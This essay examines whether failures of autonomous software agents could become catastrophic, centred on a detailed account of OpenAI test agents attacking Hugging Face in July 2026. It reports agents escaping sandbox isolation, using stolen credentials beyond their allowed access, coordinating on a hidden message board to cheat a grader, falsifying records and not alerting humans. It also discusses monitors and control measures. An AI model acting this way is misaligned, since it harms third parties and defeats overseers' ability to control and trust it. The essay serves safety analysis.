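# Whether failures of autonomous software agents can cause catastrophic or existential harm

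## Software agents, incidents and the meaning of catastrophe

A software agent is an AI system that carries out software work in many steps, using tools such as a command line, with little human direction. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and companies increasingly let them run and repair the systems the code belongs to. Most agent failures waste an afternoon of someone's time, but a few have destroyed a company's database or interrupted its service for half a day. Well-informed people disagree sharply about whether such a failure could ever grow into a catastrophe, with mass deaths or worse. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a fair amount comes from people using the same few words for different things.

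### From an instruction to a changed system

A software agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model combined with an execution loop and a set of tools. The loop turns the model's text into actions, which the model cannot take on its own.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why customers can't log in and fix the problem. The loop, which is an ordinary program, sends this instruction to the model along with a list of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it, such as searching the code for the login page. The loop runs the search and sends the result back to the model. Later calls might open a file, change a line in it, then run the tests and read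 the errors. After dozens or thousands of rounds, the model replies with a plain message instead of a tool call, and the loop stops. An agent run is one agent's work on one task, from launch to stop.

An agent changes the outside world when the loop executes a call, and what it can change depends on the permissions of the account it uses. If that account can delete the customer database, so can the agent, and the deletion takes effect whether or not anyone is watching. Each party may see only part of the chain. Chocron and colleagues point out that the company hosting the model sees the text going in and out, while whoever suffers the damage sees only the actions.

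Nearly every software agent has files and a command line. Many also have credentials, the passwords and keys that services use to recognise each other, which give them access to the cloud accounts where a company rents computers and keeps its data. Agents often inherit this access from someone else. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Amazon coding agent that inherited an engineer's elevated access for a bug fix and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Agents can also reach other agents by sending messages, sharing a database or launching new ones. Runs that exchange information and act together form an agent collective, whether or not anyone intended it.

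Careful developers put agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent apart from other agents, internal systems and the internet. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one such arrangement at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each agent had a command line, a file editor, its own branch of the code and a connection to a shared database, but no internet access, and a second AI system checked every command before it ran. Many agents run with far fewer safeguards. Wang and colleagues found that what a person can see, stop or undo when an agent fails depends on how the agent is set up, not only on the model. The people cut off by the Amazon outage had never interacted with the agent.

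### How many agents, and for how long

Martin's example also shows the scale at which agents can work. In the experiment, published in November 2026, 1,000 agents worked for 28.7 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with no researcher steering them. A researcher and dozens of agents had needed 11 days for an earlier version of the same proof.

Those examples are showpieces, and everyday use is smaller in scale. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The number of users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and a little over 10% of them manage three or more agents at once at some point in each week. Use is heavier inside OpenAI, where the research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, according to *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human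 research day* (Popular AI, 2026). Popular AI cautions that this figure measures running time, not discoveries or successful experiments.

Running time is also a loose measure because a long run may contain few decisions. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, the developer Blahunka (2026) timed every second of a 14.6-hour overnight run in which agents added 11 features to a phone app, one after another, while a managing agent approved the plans and merged the results. The model was working for 26% of that time, and most of the rest went on tests, builds and other waiting. Anyone who argues that longer runs are riskier therefore has to say whether the risk depends on the hours or on the number of actions.

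### Three kinds of failure

The arguments about catastrophe lean on different pictures of what goes wrong.

A *mistake* is the most familiar kind of failure, in which the agent has the right goal but does the wrong thing. In a hypothetical case, an agent clearing out old test files confuses the live folder with the test folder and deletes the payroll records.

Another kind of failure is the *competent pursuit of a wrong aim*, in which the agent does well at something nobody wanted. For example, an agent told to keep a company's error count low might switch off error logging on all 400 servers. Researchers call it misalignment when a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The example is also a small case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend.

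A *breakdown between systems* can occur even when no part is faulty. Suppose a security agent cancels any access key in unusually heavy use, and a repair agent issues a new key and retries whenever a job fails. Together, the two could lock a hospital out of its own records overnight.

These failures need different remedies. A more capable agent should make fewer mistakes, but more capability does not correct a wrong aim and may take the agent further towards it. In a breakdown between systems, each agent already does its job properly, so the fix has to be made to the connection between them, such as a limit on retries or a person with authority over both.

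Mild breakdowns between systems are easy to find, though this may sound like the most speculative of the three categories. When Martin's team ran 100 agents on a single shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk or processor capacity ran out, apparently without any one agent doing anything wrong. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday tasks, such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order, and found that in all four settings groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the larger worry that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into failures of a whole system. These findings show that breakdowns between systems do occur, but none comes near a disaster, and problems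 with a group food order are weak evidence about power grids.

Real events can fall under more than one heading. The thirteen-hour outage can be seen both as a mistake, because of the bug fix, and as a breakdown between systems, because of how an engineer's permissions passed to an agent.

Attacks by people who deliberately misuse agents are distinct from failures of the agents themselves. Chocron and colleagues distinguish the two by the operator's intent. They classify the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as unintentional because OpenAI had not meant its agents to carry it out.

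### A scale of harm

"Catastrophe" has no agreed size, but two official texts give fixed points.

The first comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, sort events by whether harm has happened and how bad it is. In their scheme an *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four sorts of harm count:

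- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A *serious* incident involves a death, serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a comparably grave harm under the other headings. An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may "test or exceed its capacity to cope" using its own resources.

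The threshold for an ordinary incident is low, since financial loss or reputational damage to a company counts as harm to property. The highest category, disaster, has no numerical threshold. A flood-control failure that overwhelmed one small town could qualify, while a much costlier failure at a rich bank might not.

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the unofficial copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in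 property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

That second condition makes the law narrower than one would expect from the headline figures. If an agent mistakenly wiped a hospital network's records using permissions it legitimately held, the event would be hard to fit under any of the three descriptions, even if a hundred patients died. A breakdown between two well-behaved agents would fit no better. The damage must also arise from a single incident, so a thousand separate million-dollar losses would not count as a catastrophe in California, whereas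 the OECD's wording deliberately allows for smaller incidents that accumulate into a serious one. The statute is therefore a useful marker of size but a poor test of whether agent failures in general can be catastrophic.

Put together with the ordinary meanings of the words, the two texts give a rough ladder. The rungs overlap in places.

| Level of harm | What it involves | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
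| Lost work | An agent overwrites a day's code | Restore a copy, or do the work again |
| Loss to one organisation | A missing database, an outage of some hours, a large bill | Days or weeks, usually complete |
| Serious incident | A death, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Partial |
| California's threshold | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Partial for people; often possible for property |
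| Disaster | A community or society may be unable to cope alone | Likely to need outside help |
| Catastrophe | Mass deaths, or many billions of dollars in losses | Years or decades, never complete |
| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future | None |

The steps are very uneven. Extinction would kill roughly 160 million times as many people as California's threshold of 50, so an argument that agents could cross the legal line does almost nothing by itself to show that they could end the species. The last row also differs in kind from those above it, because an existential catastrophe leaves nobody able to rebuild and change the rules. For this reason, some people think even a small chance of one deserves more attention than a likely outage, and others want a detailed account of how it would happen before they give the chance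 any weight.

### Incidents, hazards, near misses and precursors

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm. The OECD uses *hazard* for an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. Hazards include standing conditions, such as an agent holding an administrator's key it does not need, even if nothing has happened yet.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm, or much greater harm, but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. That works when no harm occurred, but an event that does some damage and nearly does far more is also an incident. California's law has a similar category. Developers must report within 15 days if a model uses deception to get round their controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This excludes deception in tests built to provoke it. The law's text in AGORA does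 not require an injury for an event to be reportable under this category.

A *precursor* is an earlier, smaller event that shares part of its causal path with a later, larger one. If an access key with too many permissions causes an hour's outage in March, and the same key lets a failure spread across a whole company in June, the March outage was a precursor to the June failure. An event can be safely called a precursor only in hindsight, since nobody could have known in March whether a larger failure would follow. Two events that look alike may also have no cause in common.

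Raw incident counts are weak evidence about whether agents can cause catastrophic harm. Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases, using a definition of "agent" broad enough to include both a chatbot that declared its love to a journalist and a coding agent that deleted a company's production database. A rising total might mean that agents are becoming more dangerous, that more of them are in use, or that more people are reporting on them.

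Whether failures of software agents can cause a catastrophe depends largely on three questions. Can a failure escalate, or does something (a backup, a missing permission, a person who notices) nearly always stop it first? Does risk depend on the number of agents and how long they run, so that a thousand agents running for a day are more dangerous than one agent running for a thousand days? And do small incidents, such as deleted databases and half-day outages, predict large ones?

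## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The most debated case began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into software. About 700 of the agents taking the test joined an attack on Hugging Face, which was not involved in the test. Two long accounts came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on what happened and what the company has changed since. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models' capabilities and behavior, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

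In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

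About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public could already use.

### Notes on a shared service

The trouble started in training two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't access. It kept looking for a workaround, and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing protein file left a note on the same service asking any agent that found the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes on the service and began adding their own.

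By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly because of what they had read in the notes. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed unauthorized internet access.

A month later, on 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

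The activity went on for another week. Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the package service and brought it down. On 5 July, investigators discovered that agents had been running the service as administrators. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement without the known vulnerability. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

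By then OpenAI staff had spotted the message board at least twice. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage were not aware of the board or its significance. They treated the problem as a security fault in one service and repaired that service. But the research model had been in training while the first notes were up, and deleting them did not change what it had learned. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of these early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

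### 8 to 13 July

When testing resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. A few were back on the internet early on 8 July. That evening an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" in its reasoning when it found the board.

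On 9 July a new agent with the same task as the board's founder, and a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes and began assigning work. Most of the work was on ways to fool the test's grader, and little of it involved Hugging Face. The focus began to shift toward Hugging Face on 10 July, when an agent found and shared with the others login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the web.

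Early the next morning, the same agent extracted private data from Hugging Face's servers, and by about 16:00 UTC another agent was running its own commands on them. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access across several groups of machines.

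At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Traffic on the board fell sharply and had not recovered when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Some of the worst thefts came after the attack seemed to be fading. According to OpenAI's table of events, the agents copied Hugging Face's private source code at 00:50 on 13 July, almost a day after the coordinators disappeared. A much smaller group could still do serious harm with the access the larger one had gained.

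### What the agents took and what they left alone

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. They also modified a private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never went live. During the attack, they used four accounts on four other services, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first public statement.

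Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models, datasets and apps on its site, and says that checks found its published software clean. Other organisations download and run what Hugging Face hosts, so a corrupted package could have spread the damage well beyond one company. Hugging Face later published a timeline reconstructing about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. According to the timeline, the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

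The attack caused limited, short-term harm to two companies. By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and started replacing its credentials.

The agents could have done much more with the access they had. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that held a key able to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided on ethical grounds not to do either, but kept using the stolen credentials. The damage stayed small partly because the agents had no use for destruction, and not only because of Hugging Face's defences.

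### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort real warnings from noise, flagged the intrusion. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. At that point it could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were.

OpenAI also did not know that its agents were responsible. When it heard about the breach, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, while OpenAI's technical report dates it to 17 July.

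Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research network. By 19 July they had administrator control of a cluster of machines and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and got back in using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI treats this break-in as separate from the Hugging Face attack, but it finally set off the alarm.

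| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, with its source unknown |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping its ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files; Hugging Face has already cancelled some of them, and the two companies realise they are investigating the same attack |
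| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that all work using the research model's family has shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI ends all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version still running and shuts it down |

OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until nine days after they ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers. The company says that the monitoring it has since introduced, in which AI systems read the agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI checked it in hindsight, with a monitor it had improved using this incident. An alert is also useful only if staff act on it. On 27 June the right people received an alert, identified the cause correctly and let the test continue. A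 new rule at OpenAI addresses that problem more directly, because the company now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### What the agents were after

Chiefly, the agents wanted to find out how their test was scored, so that they could cheat it. ("Wanted" here refers to the aims they stated in their written reasoning.)

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got its flag by cheating. Agents that had seen their flag called themselves "poisoned". The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other attempts at the test, or details of how the grader worked.

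The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to get around a grader that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks.

Both companies first gave a different explanation. OpenAI's statement of 21 July described models determined to find test solutions, and Hugging Face also inferred in its timeline that the agents were trying to steal them. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It labelled scoring as the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, and the two motives overlap, since another agent's record might reveal a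 solution or how the scorer worked. Still, agents that could already produce the answer had little reason to steal it, so the revised explanation fits the facts better.

Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help, and some were just doing what other agents had asked. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in certain settings, and one of its researchers suggested to the investigators that this might explain why agents accepted the requests so readily. OpenAI found that agents with harder tasks and longer runs were more likely to take part.

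### Coordination and sacrifice

The agents had an elaborate division of labour. The agent that took charge on 9 July sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, nine had taken on work that originated with it. Other agents specialised in searching for credentials, building shared tools or running one part of the Hugging Face operation.

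The agents also invented rules. An agent planning a risky step could announce it and wait for objections, and others could put the step on hold or veto it. Some teams followed these rules carefully. But one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan and then went ahead, and other agents ignored requests to stop and overwrote each other's work.

Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents that were running low on budget and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One volunteer was allowed to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another, with a very large budget left, hesitated until others pressed it, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." As that remark suggests, volunteers often gave up less than it appears, because many thought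 they had already failed. But not every agent that helped was in that position, and the investigators found many cases of agents sharing discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks.

Wijk and colleagues believe that the collective reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent would probably not have reached alone. The collective never achieved its main goal, which was to find a general way to fool the grader, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

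Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes considered whether it was ethical. At least one refused to take part. More typically, an agent's reasoning ended with "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Their scruples could be inconsistent. During the attack, one agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person.

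A search of about 1,300 transcripts, each the record of a single agent run, found between three and six agents that considered reporting the attack to a human, and none of them did. One reasoned that reporting was not its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A few instead posted their concerns on the message board used by the agents carrying out the attack.

The agents got past the isolation meant to contain them and tried to falsify the records of their own work. They left false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and as far as the investigators could find, all of these entries were small-scale tests. The agents' stated reason was nearly always to fool the automated grader, and signs that they were trying to hide from people were rare and weak.

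### How far to trust the two reports

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on site over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their understanding changed considerably between visits. OpenAI later estimated that the transcripts they had for the first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. They learned of the false entries only on the third visit. The final set of transcripts covers slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

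OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with them. This scope excluded the events in May, the later break-in at OpenAI itself and the quality of the company's safeguards. It also excluded the question most relevant to catastrophe, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag in the text. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting decisions.

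The investigators' heavy reliance on AI is a more serious problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so nobody could have read more than a small fraction of them in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One AI summary did not make clear that an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but say they might have missed it.

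This affects some findings more than others. The message count and the dates of the main events come largely from stored files and logs, and Hugging Face's records support the outline of the attack. The figures for motives, and the finding that few agents considered alerting a human, depend on an AI reader's judgement and need wider margins of error.

OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period and contains far more detail on the damage, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. But it is OpenAI's account of its own failure, and Wijk and colleagues neither saw it before publication nor checked its claims. The report includes no reason for the decision of 27 June, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

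The report also argues that the attack is weak evidence of how the agents OpenAI's customers use would behave. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that come with its products. But OpenAI measured this reduction after the attack and on a single test. These safeguards also did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI had chosen to run the agents that attacked it without them.

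## The view that agent failures stay limited and repairable

OpenAI's case that the attack reveals little about its products fits a wider view that software agents will keep failing, sometimes expensively, but people will contain the damage and fix the cause. The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan leads a Princeton University team that studies how to evaluate AI agents. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that AI may transform the economy, but over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. One surprising incident therefore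 doesn't refute their view.

### Why ability is not the same as power

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep becoming more capable indefinitely. They argue that safety depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. An agent that knows everything about running a dam has no power over it until somebody connects the agent to the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor's priority is to keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they concentrate instead on giving those systems the right aims.

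On this view, limiting the harm a software agent can do mostly means limiting its access. An agent can't delete payroll records it can't reach, whatever its abilities or goals. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay borrows several tools from older branches of engineering. "Least privilege" gives each user or program only the access its task requires, circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a preset limit, and reversible designs let people undo what it did. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the approver would either start approving actions without checking them or lose business to a less careful rival.

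They also expect organisations to grant access slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of algorithms that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most used statistical techniques that were decades old. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Institutions that have experienced such failures want to see a system succeed at small jobs first. If a robot sent out for paperclips stole them to save time, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

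When a failure does occur, people learn from it. Automated trading was suspected of contributing to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, and new rules then imposed automatic halts on trading. The self-driving car company Cruise was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, and regulators revoked its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. They expect the market to reward careful companies in many industries, and regulation to cover the rest.

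To cause human extinction, an agent would need to gain far more access than anyone intended, keep it while people tried to take it away, and use it to control things that humans need to survive. People could stop the agent at any of these points by cancelling a credential or cutting the power to a building.

### The July attack as a security failure

Many security specialists' interpretations of the Hugging Face attack support this argument. Willison (2026) quoted one of them, Thomas Ptacek, the day after OpenAI admitted its involvement. Ptacek believes that a freely downloadable model from 2025, with suitable software built around it, could do the same in most networks. "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes," he wrote.

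OpenAI's technical report made some critics harsher. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security specialist Jake Williams points out that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the package service but still didn't add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit thinks the details make the company look worse because they show how many controls were missing.

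Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* argues that most of the agents' techniques were familiar from attacks by humans. It accepts that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to switch off the models' safety filters, but argues that OpenAI should then have relied more on other controls, such as strict isolation, separate credentials, limits on computing power and automatic shutdown. The agents were also conspicuous because most of what they tried failed, and Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, told defenders to use that noise to catch such attacks early.

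Some specialists also object to the word "rogue". Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable says in *Calling an AI agent "rogue" is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (Collins, 2026) that the label shifts responsibility away from the companies that run the agents. A developer looks like a victim if its agent is said to have rebelled, but it can be expected to fix a security gap it left open.

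This reading explains much of what happened, especially the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. It explains less well why hundreds of agents used the open access to attack an unrelated company. Ptacek's remark also offers limited reassurance, because if a year-old free model could break into most networks, most networks need repair. Hamiel adds that attackers have budgets and won't spend a million dollars on a ten-thousand-dollar job. That applies to criminals but not to accidents like this one, in which OpenAI paid for the whole attack without knowing it was happening.

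Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mostly side with the security specialists. They see the incidents of 2026 as primarily a security problem and think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't think companies can keep agents under control just by applying thirty-year-old security methods. They consider control of increasingly capable agents an unsolved problem that needs money and research. They would still put additional money into control before alignment, which is work on the agents' aims.

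### What the hundredfold result measured

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

There is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the trouble. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests. These make up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Without them, the test would probably have produced far less trouble.

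An attack of this size was unusual, but the factors behind it weren't very rare. OpenAI trained for persistence on purpose, because customers want agents that finish hard jobs. It also says that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. When it reviewed the training runs behind the research model, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on, as had breaking into parts of the computing environment outside the task and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication. In some cases training had rewarded the behaviour.

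OpenAI's other evidence is the hundredfold drop in break-ins when its models ran with a product's instructions and software. The comparison was with the short, generic instructions that OpenAI uses for testing research models, whereas the product's instructions tell the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. (OpenAI's report names the product as Codex in one passage and ChatGPT in another.)

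That is a large effect for a change that involves no retraining. It suggests that a model's willingness to break into systems depends heavily on how its developer sets it up, which supports the view that these failures are repairable. OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks actions that require elevated permissions before they happen. When run on records of the attack, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

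The hundredfold figure is a ratio, though, and the danger depends on absolute numbers. Suppose 10% of agents break in under the generic setup and a company launches 20,000 of them. A hundredfold reduction takes the number of intruders from 2,000 to 20. In July, a single agent found and shared the login credentials that led the others to Hugging Face. Twenty intruders might be too few to organise anything on that scale, or one of them might find a way in that causes just as much harm. The experiment measured how readily models broke in, so we can't infer from it how much less damage a collective would do.

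It also changed the instructions and the software together, so it can't show which change mattered, and it used the kind of task where the problem had already appeared. A month-long job inside a hospital's network would put different pressures on an agent. OpenAI still regards the attack as a "warning shot" about loss of control, according to IANS.

The hardest fact to reconcile with the normal-technology argument is that the attack came from a research model that was never deployed. The 2025 essay located AI's risks mainly in deployment, when businesses and the public start using a system. Cautious institutions' slow adoption of technology therefore protected nobody from this attack. Kapoor and Narayanan now admit that they paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a developer is building and testing a model. Developers will also keep having reasons to switch safeguards off in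 tests, since they can't otherwise measure what a model can do.

### Access that nobody meant to grant

The claim that access limits harm is true almost by definition if "access" means everything an agent manages to reach. The claim would be more useful if "access" meant only what somebody chose to give the agent, but the July incident is a clear counterexample to that version. OpenAI gave its agents no credentials for Hugging Face, but they found some that strangers had left on the web.

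Even when organisations grant access deliberately, they often do so before anyone has shown that it is needed or safe. The Amazon agent behind the thirteen-hour outage inherited an engineer's permissions without a record of success on smaller tasks. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) argues that organisations give control to AI, rather than AI taking it, and that they do so "one delegation at a time" because nobody is in a position to refuse. Each grant can look sensible on its own, but nobody checks how much access the agent has in total. Least privilege, which limits an agent to the access its task requires, would help, but someone has to know beforehand what the task will involve, and much of an agent's appeal is that nobody has to work that out.

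The distinction between ability and power is weaker for hacking than for most skills, because breaking into computers gives an agent access directly. An agent that excels at chemistry still needs a laboratory and people willing to do what it asks, while one that excels at finding security flaws may need only a network connection. Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They single out cyberattacks as an urgent risk with unusual properties that let agents carry them out on their own, and say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in that area.

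Limits on access therefore still protect against harm, but their strength depends on the weakest system an agent can reach, including other people's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point still holds for harms that need physical equipment or human cooperation. The July agents were not given a laboratory or a power station and did not obtain one.

### Caution under competition

Events have weakened this view's expectation that organisations will be careful more than its other claims. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that market forces would be the main thing keeping people in control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. In 2026 they wrote that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". OpenAI failed to take ordinary care even though it had money and skilled security staff and knew its test was dangerous.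 A small company with a deadline is unlikely to do better.

Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. McKee notes that the heads of the largest AI companies described the same pressure in September 2026, when they said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

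The 2025 essay had anticipated part of this objection. It noted that dangerous races have been common in industry, from steamboats to meatpacking, and that they ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of poor safety. It also described a race that regulation hadn't ended, in which social media companies competed to recommend ever more compelling content. Regulators were slow to act, partly because it is harder to trace a social harm to a product than to trace an injury to the self-driving car that caused it.

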